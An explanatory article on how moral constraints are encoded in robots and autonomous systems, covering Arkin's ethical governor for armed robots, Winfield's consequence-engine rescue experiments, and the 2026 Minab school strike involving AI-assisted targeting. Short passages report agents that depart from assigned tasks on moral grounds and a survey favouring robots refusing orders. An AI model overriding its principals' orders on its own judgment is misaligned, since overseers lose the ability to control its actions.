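# Moral and ethical constraints on automated machines: how they are encoded and checked at run time

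## Cyber-physical systems and the idea of machine ethics

In a cyber-physical system, software senses the physical world and acts on it. Examples include robots, automated cars, aircraft on autopilot and networked medical devices. The US National Science Foundation's funding programme *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* describes them as engineered systems that depend on closely joining computation with physical processes. The US standards institute NIST, in its entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists health care, emergency response, traffic management, manufacturing, defence and energy supply among their uses. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour meets moral standards, whereas the wider ethics of technology is concerned with how people ought to use machines.

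*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) notes that industrial robots, which can hurt people, have been in use since at least the 1980s, but in separate spaces that only trained staff may enter. The machines that did share space with the public, such as automated pool cleaners, could do no physical harm. Automated cars and assisted-living devices can do harm and also move among people. Designers could once deal with moral questions during development, because each system had one job in one setting. When anyone can adapt the software to unpredictable tasks, some of those questions remain open until run time, when the machine is operating.

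### From sensing to action

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home has to bring a resident her morning medicine and finds her door closed. Its camera registers the door, its microphone picks up running water, and its clock reads 8:05. From these readings the software forms the beliefs that the door is closed, that the resident is inside, and that she is probably washing. In the next step, called action selection, the robot compares the actions open to it, such as opening the door, knocking, waiting in the corridor or calling a nurse, and picks one. If it knocks, it changes the world, because the resident now knows that someone is outside and may answer. The loop then starts again with a new sound at the microphone.

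Engineers call the pattern "sense, plan, act". *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) adds beliefs as a separate element in every layer of its design, because no system observes its surroundings perfectly. A belief in this sense is stored information that the program treats as true, often with a probability attached, and the word doesn't imply consciousness. The machine's beliefs about its surroundings make up its world model, and ground truth is the actual state of those surroundings. Damm and colleagues say that in any design, beliefs about everything relevant to the machine's goals should come within a certain margin of ground truth after a certain delay, with both the margin and the delay depending on the goal.

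They also list ways real systems fall short. Sensors have a limited range. Radar waves bounce off tunnel walls and produce "ghost" objects, and a camera system may mistake a person pictured in a truck advertisement for a real one. Even with perfect sensors, a machine can misjudge a situation if its world model lacks the right category. Aircraft software with no concept of volcanic ash, for example, may classify an ash cloud as hail and so omit the detour needed to avoid ash. Messages arrive late, components fail unnoticed, and attackers feed in false data. Confidence levels help to some extent, since a belief supported by several independent sensors warrants more confidence than one supported by a single sensor.

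### Values, norms and two kinds of belief

An annex to the same paper defines terms for the moral side of such systems. The table applies them to the robot at the door.

| Term | Meaning | At the resident's door |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A general view of what is good or important | Privacy; health |
| Norm | A rule about what is acceptable, whether in law or by custom | Do not enter if the person wants privacy |
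| Moral belief | A judgment about what is right, wrong or desirable | Walking in on her now would be wrong |
| Descriptive belief | What the system currently represents as true of the world or of itself | She is washing (probability 0.7) |
| Goal | A state of affairs to bring about in this situation | She has her medicine by 8:15 |

A goal is hard to place in either of the two kinds of belief. Its content is descriptive because it only specifies a state to reach, and in this sense hijackers who steer an aircraft at a building also have a goal. According to Damm and colleagues, the moral question arises when a system or a person selects a goal and ranks it above others.

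They also distinguish morality from ethics. Morality is the set of standards that people in a given place and period commonly accept, and ethics is the theoretical reflection on whether such standards are valid and legitimate. By these definitions, most "ethical robots" are at best moral, because they apply standards that people chose through ethical reflection. The field's terminology doesn't reflect this distinction, and it is too late to change it.

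Damm and colleagues assume that designers enter moral beliefs into a machine beforehand or that the machine adopts them according to its location. But they expect technical systems to hold only fuzzy versions of these beliefs, since even the German traffic regulations do not allow a single unambiguous model.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorted agents by the part that ethics plays in their workings:

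- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies.
- An implicit ethical agent carries moral considerations, usually about safety, in its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and a cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near.
- An explicit ethical agent processes moral information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.
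- A full ethical agent can also make such judgments, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

One machine can be of several kinds, and Moor allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

Every system built so far has some ethical impact, and ordinary safety equipment makes many products implicit agents. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports that humans are the only recognised full agents. Opinions differ on explicit agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines, some of them only designs, selected for being explicitly sensitive to moral variables. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) placed even a sophisticated explicit agent in science fiction, although several of the 48 already existed. The disagreement is mostly about how much to require of an explicit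 agent. The survey required a program that takes moral variables into account, while Moor wanted sensitive judgment across many situations. The robots, aircraft programs and cars that researchers have tested mostly meet the survey's requirement but not Moor's, since each applies a few principles in a narrow setting.

Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit ethical agents wherever they suffice, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while building the machine and give assurances about them. They see explicit agents as the only option where the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for engineers to do this.

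Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics has a coherent subject. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents this doubt as a dilemma. Weak versions of machine ethics reduce "having an ethics" to something that nobody would normally count as enough, for instance because it involves no reflection, while strong versions, which aim at artificial moral agents, may apply to nothing. Moor had already answered a related worry with a comparison to chess. A chess program lacks consciousness but still plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. This seems a good answer for engineering purposes, because one can ask whether a robot respects privacy without deciding whether it is a moral agent. But a chess program always has the true position of the pieces, so it easily meets Moor's condition of adequate information, which is harder for a robot in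 a nursing home to meet.

### Consequences and rules

Consequentialism judges an action by its results. In the version that machine builders mostly use, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, or "utility", overall. A consequentialist machine therefore has to predict the outcomes of each action, give each outcome a number and choose the action with the highest total. Where outcomes are uncertain, it can weight each number by the outcome's probability, choosing the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how far ahead to look and which results the action caused. They also note that different measures of well-being can give different answers, that adding up one person's loss and another's gain may itself be wrong, and that the calculation may take longer than the situation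 allows.

Deontology judges an action by whether it accords with moral rules or duties. A rule can require an action (an obligation), forbid it (a prohibition) or allow it (a permission). Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these concepts, commonly defines all three in terms of one. A prohibition on entering the room is an obligation not to enter, and entering is permitted when no prohibition applies. Rules are harder to program than they look because each exception makes a rule longer and because rules can conflict. The care robot may have an obligation to deliver the medicine by 8:15 and a prohibition on entering while the resident wants privacy. If she does not come to the door, the robot cannot satisfy both, so someone must decide in advance which rule takes priority.

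Sources disagree about whether consequentialist or deontological machines are easier to build. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* holds that a consequentialist robot looks feasible while a deontic one is much harder to conceive. The classification by Tolmeijer and colleagues suggests the opposite, since it lists 15 entries under deontology and nine under consequentialism. Virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the agent, has no entry of its own. The answer probably depends on the tools available, because a robot with a good simulator can predict results easily, while a program written in logic can easily state rules.

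About a quarter of the surveyed approaches combine theories, for instance by following rules and turning to utility when the rules conflict. Knowing which theories an agent combines still leaves much of its behaviour undetermined. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compared an agent that only pursued its assigned task with four that could depart from the task on moral grounds. The comparison covered rescues, task completion and compliance with norms. Two of the agents shared the same mixture of rules and utility, but one also had to preserve its commitment to the assigned task, and the two behaved substantially differently.

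### Where a principle can enter the loop

A designer who wants a care robot to respect privacy can put the principle in several places. One is a filter between the planner and the robot's actions. When the planner proposes "open the door", the filter checks the proposal and blocks it if it breaks a constraint. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor" of this type, which assesses the system's options and prunes them. Because the filter is separate, engineers can examine it without examining the whole robot. But it can only remove options, so if the planner never proposes knocking, a strict filter may leave the robot standing in the corridor.

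The principle can instead be encoded as a penalty in the planner. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers set a penalty of 10 for an intrusion and 3 for late medicine. If *p* is the probability that the resident wants privacy, the expected penalty is 10*p* for entering and 3 for waiting, so the robot enters whenever *p* is below 0.3. This handles uncertainty better than a filter, which has to turn *p* into a yes or a no. However, it doesn't strictly forbid anything. If the medicine is urgent enough that the penalty for lateness exceeds 10, the robot enters even when *p* is 1.

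A third method is a rule that triggers a response to an event. For example, when the resident calls out that she is not dressed, the machine waits two minutes and tells the nurse. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe this kind of event-based reasoning, in which different events trigger different behaviour. A trigger can add an action that the planner would not have proposed, but only for events that somebody foresaw.

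Finally, the principle can be a guide that the machine learns or reads. Dennis and Slavkovik describe GenEth, a program that uses machine learning to derive a principle from the input of professional ethicists. A written guide is a set of sentences in ordinary language, which a language model applies to a description of the scene. With either kind of guide, designers don't have to code every case. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a machine that learns its guide may acquire the wrong rule or fail to extend the right one to cases unlike its training data. A language model may also misinterpret a written guide.

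### When the belief is wrong

Wherever the principle is located, the machine applies it to its beliefs. Suppose a robot has the norm "do not enter if the person wants privacy". At 7:55 the resident tells the robot to come in whenever the medicine is ready, and it stores the belief that she does not want privacy. At 8:10 she is undressing, but the robot returns, checks the norm against its stored belief and opens the door. Its moral belief was sound, but it violated the norm because its descriptive belief was out of date. The opposite error can be worse. If the robot wrongly believes that she wants privacy, it waits outside while she lies on the floor after a fall.

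In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) use logic to separate what an agent believes from what actually happens. Ideally, one would prove □¬bad, which means that nothing bad happens at any future moment. They propose instead to prove □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad happens. The proof is done by model checking, an exhaustive automatic search of a program's possible states. The resulting guarantee covers the system's decisions but not their external effects. Dennis and colleagues defend this narrower aim on the grounds that a proof about the real world needs a model of the real world, and the assumptions in such a model tend to be hidden from users.

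Dennis and Slavkovik observe that researchers throughout the machine ethics literature assume, but seldom state, that the ethical reasoner will receive the complex and sometimes subtle information it needs.

Moral theories differ on how bad the robot's mistake is. A consequentialist judges it mainly by its result, which was an intrusion on the resident. On standard deontological views, as Tolmeijer and colleagues explain them, an agent's intentions and beliefs matter, but harm it causes unintentionally and without negligence does not count against the action. That would excuse the robot only if it was not negligent to rely on a belief fifteen minutes old. It probably was negligent, because the robot could have knocked.

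A false belief matters when it changes what the system chooses. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) constructs an example in which a system is wrong throughout about another system's colour and still acts successfully. Similarly, with the values given above, the robot enters whether it puts the probability that the resident wants privacy at 0.05 or at 0.25. Designers can therefore try to tie the norm to something the robot observes more reliably than a wish, such as "do not enter unless she has answered a knock within the last minute". This norm is easier to check, but it also keeps the robot outside when she has fallen and cannot answer.

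## The ethical governor: vetoing a weapon's actions

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a filter for armed robots called the ethical governor. It blocks any use of lethal force that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its forces may or must fire. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set bounds. The US Army Research Office funded the project. The project started from the hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually act more humanely than human soldiers, as Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*.

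### From a law to a permission

Engineers first write each law or order as a constraint, which is a record with several fields. One field says whether the constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, and another gives its origin in the laws of war or the rules of engagement. An activity field switches the constraint on or off for a mission, and a classification field lets the program apply constraints in groups. Two descriptions in ordinary language, one short and one full, tell the operator what the constraint is about. The program itself reasons only with the last field, the logical form. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the logical form is:

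TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the system has identified the target as an enemy with enough certainty. The system stores the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the orders for a single mission in a short-term memory.

The governor tests the constraints against evidence. One module takes in sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence, and turns them into plain assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these assertions every time the robot's controller proposes an action, so old assertions don't stay in the governor, although old data from outside can still produce the same assertion again.

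Next, the governor tests the prohibitions. If the logical form of any active prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the attack. If none is true, at least one obligation must apply for the attack to go ahead. The governor therefore blocks an attack that the law allows but no order calls for.

The last test concerns proportionality, the principle that the harm from an attack must not be excessive for its military purpose. A collateral damage estimator picks the most effective weapon for the target and searches the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected damage. If that damage is too high for the target's importance, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. In the prototype, importance ran from 1, which justified no collateral damage, to 5, the only level that justified a high amount.

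The whole rule fits on one line:

engage if and only if A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ K

A is true when lethal force is authorised, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. D is true when the system's certainty about the target exceeds a threshold that commanders set before the mission. The Fs are the conditions of the prohibitions, and the Os are the conditions of the obligations. K is true when the estimator has found an acceptable weapon and release position. If any part fails, the governor cancels the attack or replaces it with an acceptable alternative. It also warns the operator and sends the reason to the robot's planner, which can look for another plan.

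### Two simulated missions

The team tested a prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft patrols a fixed route with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked kill zones. It finds such a group attending a funeral in a cemetery. By default, the controller tries to attack any enemy it has identified, so it proposes to fire.

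The evidence module records that the target is in the kill zone, that the system has discriminated it, that it is a group of soldiers, and that it is close to a cultural landmark, because the designers counted the cemetery as one. Both halves of the cultural-property condition are true, so one of the Fs is true and the rule fails. The governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or estimating the damage, and sends the planner the constraint responsible so that the human commander can be informed.

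A second scenario reaches the estimator. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an order requires the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The estimator starts with a 500-pound bomb and rejects a release position that would damage the hospital. It then selects one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

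The result for the taxi depends on the order of the search. The estimator minimises casualties for one weapon at a time and moves to a smaller weapon only when the damage from the larger one is unacceptable. In the prototype's invented data, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and a Hellfire missile 20%. Because the bomb passed, the estimator never tested whether the missile would have spared the taxi. A designer could reasonably defend or reverse that order, but it is a moral choice, and a lawyer reading the list of constraints would not find it because it is in the search procedure.

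These demonstrations showed that the program applies its constraints as intended when it has the right evidence. They did not test whether a robot could obtain that evidence, because the simulator supplied the enemy's identity and the nature of the buildings. Arkin and colleagues say they assume accurate target discrimination, which they call "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

### A computed "guilt" that takes weapons away

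Since the governor's damage estimates can be wrong, the team added a second component, the ethical adaptor, for use after an attack. It compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage reported by the robot's sensors, ground forces and other sources. If the actual damage of any type exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a variable called guilt. The designers say the name does not imply that the robot feels anything.

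They adapted the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

guilt = *a* × (β − θ)

The term β is a weighted sum of the harms, plus an adjustment from operator input. θ is a threshold fixed for the robot at the start of the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. The weights in the demonstration were arbitrary:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
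| Each friendly casualty | Infinite (guilt goes straight to the maximum) |
| Each noncombatant casualty | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target justified | 25 |

In the simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. With both excesses counted as a single step, guilt rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. That exceeds the threshold for the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor disables the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more noncombatants than predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the aircraft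 can still do reconnaissance.

The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The other 56.25 come from the excess over what the target justified. If the governor had predicted and accepted both the deaths and the damage to the building, the comparison would have triggered no guilt, so the adaptor in effect responds to bad forecasts. The scaling factor is similarly odd, because the same attack would add 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

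The adaptor can only remove weapons from the set available for the rest of the mission. Unless an operator overrides the adaptor, the guilt value never falls in the field and the weapons stay disabled until a review after the mission. The adaptor can't change a constraint, correct the damage model or work out why the forecast failed, which is why the helicopter in the demonstration made the same kind of error twice. The design includes a review that could turn such errors into new prohibitions, but the team had not built it. The adaptor also depends on someone noticing the harm, and it would not have counted the two deaths without the ground forces' report.

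A person must be accountable for any override. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) presents a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission and discusses what follows when operators override the system. The public may be less comfortable with overrides than the designers were. In the project's online survey, summarised in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

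### Objections and Arkin's replies

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that telling a combatant from a civilian takes human judgment. A similar difficulty arises in the governor's own algorithm, which withholds fire and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner when an enemy has surrendered or is wounded. This rule is easy to program, but it protects someone who surrenders only if the robot can recognise the surrender, and people surrender in many ways, some of them ambiguous.

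Arkin predicts that machines will surpass soldiers at discrimination because they can process information faster, carry more kinds of sensor and draw on data from many vantage points at once. He also argues that a robot has no need to defend itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain and move to get a better view. The second argument is stronger because it does not require the robot to see better than a soldier. But it applies only when the robot registers its own uncertainty, since a wrong identification made with high confidence still passes the threshold.

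Proportionality raises a different problem, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. Arkin and colleagues justify their simple logic by arguing that the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. That seems right for a rule such as the one protecting hospitals, but it doesn't justify the estimator's five levels of importance and acceptable damage, which the team made up for the demonstration. They add that the governor considers more options than a typical soldier would and tries to reduce civilian deaths where a soldier might only tolerate them, but a machine could do both and still use the wrong values for acceptable damage.

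The philosopher Andreas Matthias has questioned whether the concept of an ethical governor is philosophically sound. One reason to doubt that the governor is ethical is that it enforces law and orders, and the force that uses the weapon writes the rules of engagement, including every obligation to fire. If those orders are unjust but break no encoded law, the governor will enforce them. Arkin and colleagues concede a related point, that their robot has no model of compassion. They reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, for civilians, the wounded and others, so a robot that obeys them strictly shows it in its behaviour. This is a fair defence of the governor as a means of legal compliance, but calling it ethical claims more than that.

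It is unclear whether any military adopted the design. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback", although the Defense Department kept talking to him. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for rating how legally and ethically ready an autonomous weapon is.

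### Health care and industry

Arkin meant the architecture to be general. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hoped to extend the adaptor from guilt to compassion, empathy and remorse for robots that look after children or older people. Arkin and colleagues thought ordinary predicate logic was enough for the battlefield, but that health care would need deontic logic because it requires deeper reasoning about duties.

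After a veto, the armed robot can fall back on doing nothing, which the formal design always permits. That is mostly reasonable for a weapon but not for a care robot, so later rule enforcers for care robots have to require actions as well as block them.

Industrial machines have the same problem in emergencies. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, propose building an ethical controller into such machines from the design phase. The controller selects among three strategies, which draw on duties and on consequences, based on the type of event it senses and the state of the system. They allow for combinations of event and state that may be unknown in advance. Their two case studies are a fire on an autonomous train and a fire in an autonomous plant.

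A fire on a train shows why the state matters. A fixed rule to stop is sensible beside an open platform but could be fatal in a long tunnel, where it may be better to keep going to the exit. A controller that uses the train's position can treat the two cases differently, while a pure veto could only forbid one of the two actions. The case studies illustrate how the controller would be used and give reasons for using it, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform when a smoke detector is faulty or the train's position is unknown.

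### US policy and the strike on Minab

The US military has so far put more of its AI into software that helps people choose targets than into robots that fire by themselves. Its main platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, computer vision and generative AI among its functions. In March 2026 a Pentagon memo set out to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it.

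Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is the central document on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most such weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The limits on these weapons became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted a promise that the military would not use its model, Claude, in weapons that can identify and fire on targets.

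On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead and has identified 123 of them as children. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) shows at least eight impact sites across the compound and the school.

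The building had once been part of the base. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, that watchtowers had been removed, and that public entrances and a painted sports field had been added. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military when the agency sent the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

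Accounts of how the label survived rely mostly on unnamed officials. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports from 凤凰网, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or identifying flaws in the intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) also mentions cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

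CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven or reached different people. They call for different remedies, however, because the first suggests that a check was missing and the second that people could skip it.

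The role of AI is also in dispute. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, in The Decoder, says that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) cautions against attributing core decisions to Claude, which is one component of a much larger system. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If the newspaper's sources are right about the target data, the error existed before Maven displayed the building. Speed may still have made the error harder to catch. GZERO Media (2026) cites reporter Katrina Manson's finding that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check those targets eroded.

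The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that no US official offered evidence for this. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering the usual intelligence review. The same month, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

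No published account describes an ethical governor in this chain of decisions, and one would probably have permitted the strike. A prohibition on attacking schools applies only when the evidence identifies the building as a school, and the target data listed it as a military site. A constraint on the evidence itself would be more useful, such as a prohibition on attacking any fixed site that nobody has re-verified within a set number of months. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software already gave warnings of this kind, but officials could proceed without acting on them.

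## The consequence engine: a robot that predicts harm before it acts

A governor that can only veto actions cannot make a robot help someone. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that leaves its own task to keep another robot, standing in for a person, from falling into a hole. A component called a consequence engine simulates what would happen after each action the robot could take next, and the robot uses the results to decide when to intervene.

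Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, believed until 2014 that a moral machine was impossible. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) traces his change of mind to an everyday case. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably intervene, which requires both good will and the ability to predict where the person is going. Engineers could already make such predictions with the simulators they routinely used to test control programs before running them on a real robot. The new idea was to run the simulator as part of the robot while it operates.

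### Simulating every option

The engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. Every half second it goes through the same loop:

1. It sets up the simulation to match the current positions and headings of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. It simulates one possible next action, together with the movements it expects from the others.
3. It scores the predicted outcome for danger, once for the robot and once for each person.
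4. When it has done this for every action, it applies a short rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller's action selection.

Computing speed limits how much the engine can simulate before it acts. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave 300 seconds of simulated time. The team used that time to simulate about 30 actions, each for 10 seconds ahead. Simulating 20 seconds ahead would have left time for only 15 actions.

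Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. This suits a robot that only has to avoid harm. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* summarises one such test, in which a robot with the engine had to reach the end of a corridor and keep a safe space around itself while five other robots moved about at random. A rescue requires more than inhibiting bad actions, and in that case the engine's rule may leave the controller only one action.

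### One choice in numbers

Suppose a robot and a human are near a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. Winfield and colleagues score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and give a low-speed collision a 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
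| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the lowest danger to the human. The human's danger scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, moving ahead right and bumping into the human. A robot that minimised only its own danger would turn left or stand still.

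Adding the two columns would give the same answer here, since the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10. But if the collision would destroy the robot, the collision's total would rise to 14, and a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall. Under the rule, the robot would still choose the collision, because its own safety counts only when the human's scores are equal. When the robot is too far away to help, every action scores 10 for the human, so the robot chooses the action that is safest for itself.

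Winfield and colleagues point out that this resembles science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical.

### One robot to rescue

The team tested the idea with e-pucks, small research robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A (for Asimov) ran the engine and had a goal on the far side of the hole. Robot H, the stand-in for a human, could not sense the hole and drove straight at it. But H turned away from obstacles, so A could keep it out of the hole by getting in its way.

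With 30 actions, the designers could no longer write the scores by hand. Each action was now a drive to a point on a grid, and a formula scored each point. One term in the formula improved the scores of points closer to A's goal. A second, stronger term improved the scores of points closer to H, but only when the simulation showed H in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that, with suitable weights, such a sum reproduces the rule's strict priorities.

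In the first trial, A was alone and steered round the hole every time. In the second, A set off for its goal, turned aside when the simulation showed H falling into the hole, came close enough to make H swerve, and then continued. It saved H in every run. The simulation assumed that H would move in a straight line at constant speed, which was not quite true of the real robot. But A predicted again from updated positions every half second, so the error shrank as the robots approached each other.

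### Two robots to rescue

For the third trial the team added another stand-in, H2, as far from the hole as H. They deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
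| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the runs where A saved neither robot, it had time to save at least one. In the videos, it started towards one robot, turned almost immediately towards the other, and arrived too late for both, a behaviour Winfield calls dithering.

It happened because the engine made the decision afresh in every cycle and kept no record of the previous one. When H and H2 are in equal danger, the best points for rescuing each have nearly equal scores, so a few centimetres of movement can reverse their order. In one failed run, A detected the danger to both robots at 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance about ten cycles later, at 10.5 seconds. A also couldn't easily make up for a false start, because it could cover at most a metre in ten seconds, while H covered 70 cm.

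The successes were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the simulation showed one of them in danger slightly earlier, and A began that rescue before the other robot entered the calculation. The 58% success rate therefore mostly reflects how often these chance differences put one robot in danger first, and would probably have been lower with more precise starts.

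### What commitment would gain and cost

*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) attributes the robot's dithering to its lack of memory, but calls sticking to the first decision "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, because saving one robot is clearly better than saving none. A robot that kept to its first decision would probably have saved one of the two in most of the 14 failures, although the team did not report testing this.

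It is more convincing as a general warning. The constant re-evaluation that caused the dithering also corrected A's prediction errors when there was only H to save. If A had committed itself to H, it would have kept driving towards H even after H had turned away by itself, or after H2 was the only one it could reach. Dithering also does less damage when there is more time. In Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine*, the caption to a video of humanoid robots describes an "indecisive robot" that can save both robots in danger.

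A designer can compromise by letting the robot switch only when the new option is better by a set margin. The margin is a moral choice, because it determines how much better a second rescue must look before the robot abandons the first. If the scores are equal at the outset, the robot also needs a way to choose whom to rescue. A random choice would work without anyone having to rank the two people.

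### A humanoid that follows Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the approach to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Simulation theory holds that people think by mentally rehearsing actions and their effects. Two small tables replaced the hole, and the experimenters marked one of them as dangerous. One robot stood in for a human and could walk to a table or give the robot with the engine a spoken order to go to one. The robot with the engine considered at most five destinations: the two tables and three points where it might block the stand-in's path.

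It computed safety from *d*, the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an action would leave the human's safety above 0.75 (a distance of more than about 36 cm), the robot ranked it by the robot's own safety and by whether it obeyed the order. It ranked all other actions by the human's safety alone.

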